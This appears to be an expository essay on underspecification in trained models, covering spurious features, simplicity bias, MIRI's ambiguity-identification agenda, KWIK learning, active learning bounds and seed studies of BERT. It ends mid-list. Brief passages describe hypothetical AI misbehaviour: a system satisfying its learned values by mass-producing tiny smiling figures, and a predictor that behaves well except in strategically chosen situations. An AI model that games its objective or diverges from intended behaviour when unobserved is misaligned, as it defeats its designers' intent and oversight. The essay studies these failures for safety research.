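# Underspecification in trained models and methods that learn several hypotheses and ask which is meant

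## Several rules can fit the same training data

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on test data like its training data but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition, but the idea is older and is usually illustrated with a story about tanks. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network (a program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights until its answers match a set of examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. It classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photographs and found that it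 did no better than chance. All the original tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest in sunshine, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from the early 1990s onward, and they contradict each other. In some, the tank pictures are the sunny ones, in others the contrast is between American and Russian tanks, and in one the difference comes from how the film was developed. The story likely grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), notes that a printed version from 1992 already calls it a "legend". The effect is easy enough to produce on purpose, though. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis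 generation*, trained an image classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests and trees. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but it no longer did so cleanly on new pictures, where brightness tracked tanks less closely.

Every training photograph in the story is labelled "tank" or "no tank". Standard training adjusts the weights to minimize the average error on such labelled examples. A large network could do this by memorizing each of the hundred pictures, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished model on those. This held-out testing detects memorization, but it can't detect a network that relies on the weather, because the held-out photographs were taken on the same cloudy and sunny days as the rest, and a cloud detector labels them all correctly.

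Data drawn in the same way as the training set are in-distribution. The Pentagon's photographs, in which clouds and tanks did not reliably appear together, were off-distribution. The tank is the intended feature, the property the designers meant the model to use, and the cloud is a spurious feature, one that happens to accompany the tank in the training data.

### Four rules and two missing labels

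In a small example, each input has two yes/no features, x1 and x2. The training data contain only (0,0), always labeled 0, and (1,1), always labeled 1. Four rules fit these data. One copies x1, one copies x2, one (AND) answers 1 only if both features are 1, and one (OR) answers 1 if at least one is.

| Rule | (0,0), in training | (1,1), in training | (0,1), never seen | (1,0), never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
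| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only these four rules fit the training data. A rule gives one of two answers for each of four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training data fix two of the four answers, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. All four score 100% on held-out data of the same kind, however large the held-out set is.

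Now suppose someone labels a single case of (0,1). A label of 0 leaves x1 and AND, while a label of 1 leaves x2 and OR. The two rules in each pair disagree about (1,0), so a label there determines which one is meant. If x1 means "there is a tank" and x2 means "the sky is overcast", the two missing cases are an empty forest under cloud and a tank in the sun.

Two labels were enough only because the list was short. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and if the training data cover k of them, 2 to the power (2ⁿ − k) rules fit. For ten features and two training cases, that is 2¹⁰²² rules, and the next label at most halves the number. So a learner that asks a person for labels also needs a way to narrow the rules to a few plausible ones.

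People trained on incomplete examples also end up with different rules. In the late 1980s Pavel, Gluck and Henkle, in *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, asked 78 people to make a diagnosis from four symptoms, each present or absent. Training covered eight of the sixteen possible patterns, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 rules that fit. Of the 39 people who learned those eight, 15 answered the remaining patterns as if they were checking whether the last two symptoms matched, and 24 answered in other ways. The experimenters also enumerated the smallest networks that could do the task and found eight different ways of sorting the new patterns, only three of which appeared in people's answers, so keeping the network small did not make it generalize as people do.

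*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the ε-optimal set as every rule f whose expected error on the training distribution, L(f), is at most ε. If ε is tiny, any two rules in the set give nearly identical answers on in-distribution data, so no held-out set from that distribution can distinguish them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, a held-out score is not a reliable way to choose the model that will do best off-distribution.

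### Which rule training picks

Standard training returns one rule and doesn't show whether others fit the data equally well. Which rule it returns depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details of training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In the two-feature example, the smallest possible network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and answers 1 when the result is positive. Plain gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Because x1 equals x2 in both training cases, every adjustment changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as the seed set it. If w1 starts far enough above w2, the network learns the rule x1. If w2 starts far enough above w1, it learns x2, and if the two start close together, it learns a rule that treats the features alike. The held-out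 score is 100% in every case. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a similar effect in full-sized networks, where models that differ only in their seed get the same score on held-out data but different scores on other tests.

The example is artificial in that x1 and x2 are equally easy to read. In a photograph, brightness is much easier to read than a half-hidden tank. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest rule that fits, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so that either half was enough to get the label. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but four standard networks trained on the stacked pictures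 ignored the photographs. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. In a further, synthetic dataset, the easy feature was only 95% accurate and the harder ones were perfect. The networks still relied on the easy feature, which lowered their accuracy by five points.

Colour is another easy feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of simple shapes in which properties such as colour, shape and size always indicated the same label. They then tested networks on combinations where the properties indicated different labels, so each answer showed which property the network was using. All three kinds of network they tried preferred colour, and the order of preference stayed consistent across ten random initializations. They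 argue that far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to reach a simple rule. More recent work surveyed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also indicates that the usual designs and starting weights strongly bias networks toward simple functions.

This makes comparing seeds a less reliable test. If networks trained from different seeds disagree, that is good evidence that more than one rule fits the data, but agreement is much weaker evidence that only one does, because ten networks may all have learned to use colour. Training an ensemble, a set of models for the same task, in the ordinary way and pooling the answers doesn't help much either. When Shah and colleagues tried this on their datasets, the ensembles still relied only on the simplest feature.

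### Noise, disagreement and structural conflict

Several other problems with training data look like underspecification but need different remedies. One is wrong labels. If one in ten of the (1,1) cases were mislabeled 0, all four rules would lose the same amount of accuracy and stay tied. Collecting more data of the same kind would help average out the labeling mistakes, but it wouldn't break the tie.

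Annotators can also disagree because a case is unclear. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that models should then learn the spread of votes, and that a majority vote throws information away. Models they trained on the full spread were more uncertain on the examples that divided people. But that is uncertainty about cases the annotators have seen. In an underspecified dataset, annotators may agree on every training case, and they would agree on the missing ones too. For example, they would all label a photograph of a tank in the sun as a tank, but that label is missing because the dataset contains no such photograph.

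Underspecification is most often confused with what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, where the spurious feature improves in-distribution accuracy. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors draw ink marks around lesions they judge suspicious, and they may base that judgment partly on information missing from the photograph. The best possible predictor on those photographs therefore has to use the ink, but a tool meant to help make the diagnosis would not have ink marks to use.

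Colored MNIST, a dataset introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has the same conflict. *Fishr* (2021) gives the figures used here. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), but the designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads every digit's shape correctly scores 75%. They also colour the digits so that colour matches the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both halves, and a procedure that only minimizes training error will tend to use it. In the test data, colour matches the label 10% of the time.

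In the tank story, a real tank detector would also have scored 100%, so training could have produced one. In structural conflict, the intended rule fits the training data less well than another rule does, and a model that uses it gets a lower held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues add that structural conflict should produce the same defect in every identically trained model, whereas the models they studied diverged.

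### Complete and partial correlation

In the tank story, the two-feature example and the stacked digits, the spurious feature always matches the intended one in the training data. Lee and colleagues call this complete correlation. Benchmarks more often have partial correlation, with a few exceptions in the training data. The standard one is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which was made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

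The 56 images of waterbirds on land refute the rule "land background means landbird". But a large network can memorize that few exceptions, and a model that gets all of them wrong loses little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst.

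The usual remedy is to give the rare images more weight in training. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes reweighting, which divides the error on each example by its group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so the error on each one is multiplied by about 86. Sagawa and colleagues used a related method that trains directly on whichever group has the highest error. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to about 85%, provided they also kept the network from fitting its training images perfectly. When they did not do this on a dataset of celebrity faces, the method did no better than standard training (worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both), because a network that fits every training image perfectly has no training error left to reweight. These methods also need a group label for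 each image, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that such labels are often missing in practice.

The method cannot work if the training data contains no exceptions, that is, if both the landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are removed. Without examples from those groups, there are no errors to multiply, however large the weight.

Adding data of the same kind also fails when the spurious cue is completely correlated with the intended one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) helps explain why. It models training as a search for the rule that minimizes C + N·D, where C is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple spurious rule has a lower C but a higher D than the intended rule, so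 it has the lower total on small datasets. The intended rule has the lower total once N exceeds the difference in C divided by the difference in D. (Beyond that point, more data can also hurt, because with enough of it a network may take up complicated cues that are accurate in training but useless elsewhere.) Under complete correlation, both rules predict the labels equally well, so the difference in D is zero and the simpler rule has the lower total at every N.

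Lee and colleagues tested this with the stacked digits and photographs. They made the photograph the intended feature and evaluated the models on pictures that paired digits and vehicles freely. Standard training and two methods designed for partial correlation did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's running example is a dataset of cows on grass and camels on sand, where one classifier could use the animal and another the background. Labeling one picture of a cow in the desert would decide between them, but the training data contains no such picture, so someone has to find one.

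## The request for AI that notices ambiguity and asks, 2008 to 2017

A careful person looking through the tank photographs might have noticed that none showed a tank in sunshine, and asked for one. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked for programs that would do the same. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, called this problem ambiguity identification. They asked how to find the dimensions that the training data neglect, given a training set and a model of the world. They also described a good case to ask a person about, one that resembles the earlier training data but differs along the neglected dimension, as a photograph of a tank in sunshine would.

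Researchers who wanted AI to notice ambiguity were concerned more with goals than with photographs. They expected that AI systems would have to learn what to value from labelled examples, because nobody can write out human intentions in full. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a training set in which real scenes of happy people are rated high and real scenes of pointless suffering are rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are valuable. A system following that rule could score very well by building cheap animatronic figures that smile. The training set has no such figure with a low rating, because nobody thought to include one.

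A gap in the data does more harm in a system that pursues a goal than in a classifier, because the system may steer toward cases in the gap, while a classifier goes wrong only on those it happens to meet. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it often drives the others to extreme values. Nearly everything in human experience that looks happy is about two metres tall and has the moral worth of a person, so the examples show no variation in size or worth. But a system can produce the largest number of happy-looking figures by making them tiny and morally worthless.

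Asking about every neglected dimension would not work, because any training set neglects a great many. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. This order would seem absurd to a person, but if every happy figure in the data has a brain and stands in a light breeze, the system can't tell from the data whether either feature matters. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact criterion that identifies the ambiguities that matter. A system with a good model of people might also predict that they care more about brains than breezes, but its designers would still have to make it use that prediction correctly.

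In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues restated the request in terms of ordinary machine learning and put it first in a list of eight research problems. They wanted systems that detect and report cases where the training data leave the correct classification highly underdetermined, and that consult the user only when necessary. They also set a strict standard, that the system should make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They included a story similar to the tank story but less doubtful, which the computer scientist Tom Dietterich had told them about his own laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to distinguish the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

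### One boundary, or several ideas of it

*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an Arbital page by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why the request may differ from a problem computer scientists had long studied, that of designing programs that ask for labels. In Yudkowsky's version of the tank story, the tanks stood in sunshine. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner would probably pick it up first. The learner would then ask about the cases nearest the boundary between bright and dark, which might be fields of random pixels at medium brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, labels each of them "not a tank", and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks.

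Every answer in this exchange is true, and each one places the boundary more exactly, but the boundary still separates pictures by brightness. The learner has assumed that its basic idea is right and has asked only about the details. Yudkowsky wanted it to notice that more than one plausible idea fits the labels. A person looking at the same photographs might ask whether the sender meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, or might draw a new picture that fits only one of these categories.

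The page contains some ideas but no method. One is to generate random instances of the learned concept and check whether a second program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. Random bright fields look nothing like photographs of tanks, so this check would reveal that the real examples share something the learner has missed. Another is to block the learned concept, train again, and see whether a substantially different one emerges. Neural methods that appeared a few years later learn disagreeing hypotheses in much this way.

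Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image. On this view, the difficulty is motivating the system to ask. The reply was that a system may be using induction to learn what a "user" is and what one wants, so it can't take that knowledge for granted whenever it draws an inference. Christiano agreed, but thought that earlier and easier inferences could guide later ones if designers were careful about how much to trust the lowest level.

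### Asking where hypotheses disagree

Active learning, in which the program chooses which examples a person should label, is the theory closest to the request. In query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, the program keeps several hypotheses that fit the labels so far and asks about inputs on which they disagree, so any answer counts against at least one of them. A committee of the rules x1 and x2 from the two-feature example would skip (0,0) and (1,1) and ask about (0,1).

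The number of labels such a learner needs depends on how quickly the disagreement shrinks as it rules out hypotheses. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient, in 2007. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) defines it using the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction r of the data. The share of the data on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree, divided by r, gives a ratio. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio reaches for any r above the acceptable error ε.

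Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each hypothesis is a cutoff, with "yes" above it and "no" below. The hypotheses within r of the true cutoff disagree only on a strip of width 2r around it, so the coefficient is 2, and a few well-chosen labels are enough to locate the cutoff closely. Now suppose that each hypothesis is a short interval of "yes" and that the true rule answers "no" everywhere. Each interval of length r differs from the true rule on only a fraction r of the data, but together these intervals cover the whole range. The ratio of the region of disagreement to r is therefore 1/r, and the coefficient rises to about 1/ε. A learner may then have to search almost the whole range to rule out a "yes" interval.

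In both calculations, "share of the data" means the share under the distribution from which the examples come, so the theory cannot detect underspecification. On the source data of the two-feature example, the four rules x1, x2, AND and OR never disagree, so their coefficient is zero, and a learner that picks its questions from such data finds nothing to ask. Taylor and colleagues similarly complained that most work on active learning assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or test examples from a distribution that the learner could already sample. Using a system can make the second assumption false. An army that hears of a tank detector may start disguising its tanks, just as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

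### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework, usually called KWIK, that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The framework grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. The paper's opening example is a case of underspecification.

An agent repeatedly crosses a network and must find which of three paths has the lowest total cost. Each step has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent isn't given them. It first takes the middle path, which has a total cost of 13, and observes that a step with features (1,1,1) costs 3 and a step with features (1,0,0) costs 1. Any weights fit these observations as long as the first is 1 and the other two add up to 2. If the agent uses the weights 1, 1 and 1, it estimates the top path's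 cost at 14 and keeps taking the middle path forever, though the top path really costs 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. A step with features (0,1,1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the observations. The cost of a (0,0,1) step depends only on the third weight, which the observations don't determine, so the learner marks that cost as unknown. The agent provisionally assumes that the unknown step is free, which gives it a reason to try the top path, and a single observation there determines all three weights.

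The general protocol runs as follows.

1. The learner knows a set H of candidate rules, the accuracy ε that its answers must reach, and a permitted probability of failure δ. The environment picks the true rule from H and may choose the worst one for the learner.
2. In each round the environment presents an input. It may choose any input at all, including one unlike everything before it.
3. The learner either predicts an answer or outputs ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
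4. A prediction must lie within ε of the true answer. If it doesn't, the whole run counts as a failure.
5. After ⊥, the learner observes the answer, possibly with noise.

A successful algorithm keeps the probability of a failed run below δ and the total number of ⊥ outputs below a fixed bound. In the older mistake-bound framework, which also allows arbitrary inputs, the learner discovers what it doesn't know by making errors. KWIK replaces those errors with questions, which made it attractive to people who wanted zero significant mistakes.

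If H is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can keep a list of all the rules that fit the labels so far. When an input arrives, it computes every listed rule's answer. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, receives the label, and deletes the rules that got it wrong. Every prediction it makes is correct because the true rule is always on the list. Each ⊥ removes at least one rule, and the true rule is never removed, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules at the start.

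For the four rules of the two-feature example, the bound is three questions. A run in which the intended rule is x1 needs two:

| Input | What the listed rules answer | Output | Label received | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | all answer 1 | 1 | none | x1, x2, AND, OR |
| (0,1) | x1 and AND answer 0; x2 and OR answer 1 | ⊥ | 0 | x1, AND |
| (0,1) | both answer 0 | 0 | none | x1, AND |
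| (1,0) | x1 answers 1; AND answers 0 | ⊥ | 1 | x1 |

In the third row, the learner answers correctly although it still hasn't determined which rule is right. It asks only when the remaining ambiguity affects the current case.

Li and colleagues illustrate the savings with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. Someone who doesn't know who they are and only memorizes outcomes may have to see every possible group, and 20 customers can form more than a million groups. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the listing procedure needs at most 379 questions.

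KWIK learners can be combined in a way that bears on Yudkowsky's distinction. One learner might assume that the answer is the distance from x to some unknown point, and another that it lies on a straight line. If the input 2 gives 2 and the input 8 gives 4, the first learner's point must be 4 and the second learner's line must have slope 1/3. For the input 1, they predict 3 and 5/3. Neither learner outputs ⊥ on its own, but at least one must be wrong, so the combined learner outputs ⊥ and discards any learner the label contradicts. Choosing among k such learners adds at most k − 1 questions to those that each needs to determine its own parameters.

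### Where the guarantee gives out

All this depends on the true rule being in H. Suppose the list contains only x2 and OR, while the intended rule is still x1. Both rules answer 1 for (0,1), so the learner outputs 1 without asking, but the correct answer is 0. When (1,0) arrives, the two rules disagree, so the learner asks, and the label 1 leaves only OR. After that, the learner never asks again and gets every (0,1) wrong. It gets no warning about (0,1) because neither rule on the original list gives the intended answer for that input. In the tank story, a list of a thousand brightness cutoffs would fail in the same way.

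Putting every possible rule on the list avoids this, but then the rules that fit the labels split evenly on every unlabeled input. The learner has to ask about each one, and it ends up with a memorized table instead of generalizing. KWIK doesn't supply a useful list, which has to be short enough that the learner can skip most questions and broad enough to include what the designers meant.

Some natural sets of rules are easy to learn by trial and error but can require very many questions from a KWIK learner, which must say "don't know" rather than risk a mistake. One example is the set of rules that answer "yes" only if certain features, chosen from n, are all present. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will err at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2 to the power n/2 questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes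 compared with roughly a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) allows a learner some mistakes so that it can say "don't know" less often, and gives a general but inefficient procedure for finite sets of rules. This doesn't help someone who can't accept a single serious error.

Noise increases the number of questions needed. If the label for the same input can vary, Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the probability of a "yes" to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) questions. Coming within 0.1 of the right probability with 95% confidence takes 185 labels for that one input. For linear rules with d features, the bound rises from d questions without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it.

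Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes the same limit. Neural networks are well outside these families, and the MIRI researchers proposed adapting KWIK to them as one research direction.

Real data will rarely satisfy the assumption that H contains the true rule, and Li and colleagues had listed the case where it doesn't as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowed the best rule in H to be somewhat wrong and found that learning can become substantially slower even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even when all the rules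 are linear.

### Calibrated sets and a grain of truth

Conformal prediction, developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, returns a set of labels for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true label in, say, 95% of cases. It doesn't require the correct rule to be on a list of candidates. An ambiguous input should often get several labels. Taylor and colleagues judged the guarantee too weak, because a 5% error rate is too high where one error could be disastrous, and because the guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A stream of cloudy tank photographs followed by sunny ones isn't exchangeable, and a predictor calibrated on the cloudy photographs may confidently return "no tank" for the sunny ones.

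Bayesian methods, another alternative, assign a probability to each hypothesis and become uncertain about a case when probable hypotheses disagree on it. A Bayesian tank classifier would work if it had a variable for whether light level matters, since it would then be uncertain about tanks in unfamiliar light. Taylor and colleagues wrote that this approach depends on having the right variables, which is hard in practice.

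In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk, Jessica Taylor tried to weaken the assumption. Let Q be the system's prior, the probability it gives each rule f before seeing data, and let P be an unknown "true" prior from which the world's rule is drawn. The system should do almost as well with Q as it would have done with P. Nothing guarantees this if Q and P are unrelated, so Taylor adds a grain-of-truth condition, which requires some number k such that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. The system may hold many wrong beliefs as long as it doesn't underrate any rule's probability by more than a factor of k. If Q gives each of the four two-feature rules a probability of 1/4 and the world always uses x1, the condition holds with k = 4, but if Q gives x1 a probability of zero, the condition fails for every k.

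Under this condition, summing over all the rules that fit a sequence of labels shows that Q gives the sequence at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. If a predictor's score is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each correct label, Q's score exceeds P's by at most log₂ k, however long the sequence. For k = 1,000, that is about 10 bits over the system's whole lifetime. But giving a single correct label a probability of one in a thousand also adds about 10 bits to the score, so the bound keeps the number of grave mistakes small but does not rule out the first one.

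Christiano had been working on this gap. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to check only one. A day goes well only if every answer is acceptable. If one dangerous question comes up each day, checking a question at random finds it about once in 274 years. A companion post, *Active learning for opaque predictors*, explains that the danger could be that rare because a bad hypothesis may agree with the intended one except in a few strategically chosen situations. The first label in such a situation exposes the bad hypothesis, so the aim is to find and label one of these situations before the system has acted in many of them. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* simplifies the problem to n predictors, where one is good and the others may be arbitrarily bad. It refines Christiano's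 proposal, which is to ask a person about the questions on which the predictors disagree.

This applies KWIK's approach to predictors that nobody can inspect, and still assumes that one of them is good. Taylor described the Bayesian work as unfinished, but early results suggested that a system could do well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as supervised learning from a stream of examples.

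### Finding the question in a pool of unlabelled data

A KWIK learner takes inputs as they come, but a learner that can choose its inputs often needs far fewer labels. If each question splits the remaining rules in half, 1,000 rules need about 10 questions instead of 999. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) cites Robert Nowak's 2008 condition under which a search of this kind, generalized binary search, needs a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

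The learner can ask about an input it composes, which theorists call a membership query, or about one it picks from a pool of unlabelled examples. Composing inputs gives it more freedom, but the results may have no sensible label, as *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) points out. Yudkowsky's fields of medium-bright pixels are inputs of this kind. Examples from a pool are real cases, but the pool may not contain the one the learner needs.

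Most of the recent results concern halfspaces, or linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and output "yes" if the total passes a threshold. In the worst case, choosing which examples to ask about from a pool doesn't reduce the number of questions the learner must ask. If n points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. After n − 1 answers of "no", the last point could still be a "yes", so the learner has to ask about every point.

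*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* also gives a result for a simpler kind of rule, which compares one feature with a cutoff. With d features and n examples in the pool, learning such a rule exactly takes on the order of d + log n labels, and no method can do better in general. The log n term comes from locating the cutoff by repeated halving. The d term comes from finding out which feature matters, since in an unfavourable pool each answer may eliminate only one feature. For 1,000 features and a million examples, the two terms are about 1,000 and 20, ignoring constant factors. In this setting, at least, Yudkowsky was right to treat choosing among ideas as a separate problem from locating a boundary, and in the worst case choosing takes far more labels.

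*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that choosing which examples in a pool to label gives no real advantage for general halfspaces unless the learner can draw exponentially many unlabelled examples. For bell-curve data with n features and a pool of m examples, Sharma states that the learner needs at least roughly n/(ε · log m) labels. Squaring the size of the pool only halves that number.

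Sharma also finds that, for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, a pool can match composed questions if the data satisfy two conditions. No flat surface through the origin may hold a positive share of the examples, and every range of directions or its mirror image must contain examples. If either condition fails, some cases require about 1/ε labels with a pool, compared with about log(1/ε) with composed questions. For an error of one in a thousand, that is around 1,000 labels compared with 10, again without constant factors. Source data with complete correlation break both conditions because all the examples lie where the two features are equal, so the pool has to come from somewhere else, such as unlabelled target data. Even when both conditions hold, with three or more features no pool size fixed in advance is large enough for every distribution.

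Another line of theory keeps the "don't know" answer but does not assume that some rule is exactly right. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), most inputs come from one unknown distribution, but an adversary can insert arbitrary inputs without announcing them. The learner is penalized for declining to answer ordinary inputs but not inserted ones. Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules that enclose a candidate rule from both sides. Each pair answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The labels may be arbitrary, and the algorithm's errors are compared with those of the best rule in its class. Over T inputs, the algorithm can limit both its excess errors and its abstentions on ordinary inputs to around T to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 in a million, before factors that depend on the class. The guarantees extend to some neural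 networks.

That is progress on the problem that Li and colleagues left open in 2008, but it falls short of what MIRI asked for. Earlier work that Montasser cites proves that, for some very simple classes, any learner that doesn't know the distribution will make about √T errors or abstain needlessly about √T times over T inputs, even when one rule is exactly right. For a million inputs, that is about a thousand errors or a thousand needless abstentions. Saying "don't know" also gives the learner no extra information. It sees the true label after every input or, in a harder version, only after those it answered.

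### Five criteria

Together, the requests and the theory suggest five criteria for judging a method. KWIK learning assumes that it meets the first and, if it does, also meets the second and fifth. It bounds the number of questions for small or simple sets of rules, but does not address whether the questions are relevant or whether anyone can answer them.

1. The intended rule is among the candidates. If every hypothesis is a variation on brightness, their agreement about a tank in unfamiliar light is worthless as evidence.
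2. The system flags the ambiguity before it acts on the case. Learning from the resulting error is too late where one error is unacceptable.
3. The questions are few and relevant. A system should reach the question about brains before the programmers tire of questions about wind.
4. A person can answer them. The input has to be something that the person recognizes, and the answer has to distinguish between the ideas at issue.
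5. The method survives inputs unlike the training data. A guarantee that covers only data of the training kind lapses where the candidate rules begin to disagree.

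## Equally accurate networks that generalize differently, from 2019

A direct way to look for underspecification in a real network is to train it many times, changing only the random seed, and compare the copies on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned 100 copies, which means they trained each one further on labelled examples of one task. The copies all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and in the order of the examples.

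The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies were trained on the MNLI dataset and scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from it. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

The copies differed far more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first, so a network can score well by answering "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. HANS includes pairs for which this rule is wrong. In the five types below, the second sentence never follows.

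| Type | Example | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot / The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse beside the pilot thanked the cooks / The cooks thanked the pilot | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook called / The pilot thanked the cook | 9% | 67% | 33% |
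| Conjunction | The cooks thanked the nurse and the pilot / The nurse thanked the pilot | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot / The nurse thanked the pilot | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, and a copy that always applied the overlap rule would score 0%. On pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. The copies evidently relied on overlap to very different degrees, but their MNLI scores did not reflect this. On swapped sentences, even the best copy was wrong a third of the time, so none of the 100 had reliably learned the intended rule. On passives, nearly every copy was wrong nearly every time, so comparing seeds would not have revealed a problem.

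McCoy and colleagues think many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that the random seed determines which one training reaches. They suggest networks with stronger built-in biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

### The near-optimal set and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They write F* for the set of predictors that a training procedure could return and that have near-minimal error on the training distribution. Lee and colleagues' ε-optimal set is the same idea with an explicit tolerance. A procedure that selects only for held-out accuracy returns an arbitrary member of F*, even if another member has learned what the designers intended.

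Nobody can list F* for a large network, so the protocol samples it.

1. Train several copies in the same way, changing only something arbitrary, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the copies score almost equally on held-out data, which places them in F*.
3. Give every copy a stress test, an evaluation designed to check a particular requirement that ordinary held-out data don't check.
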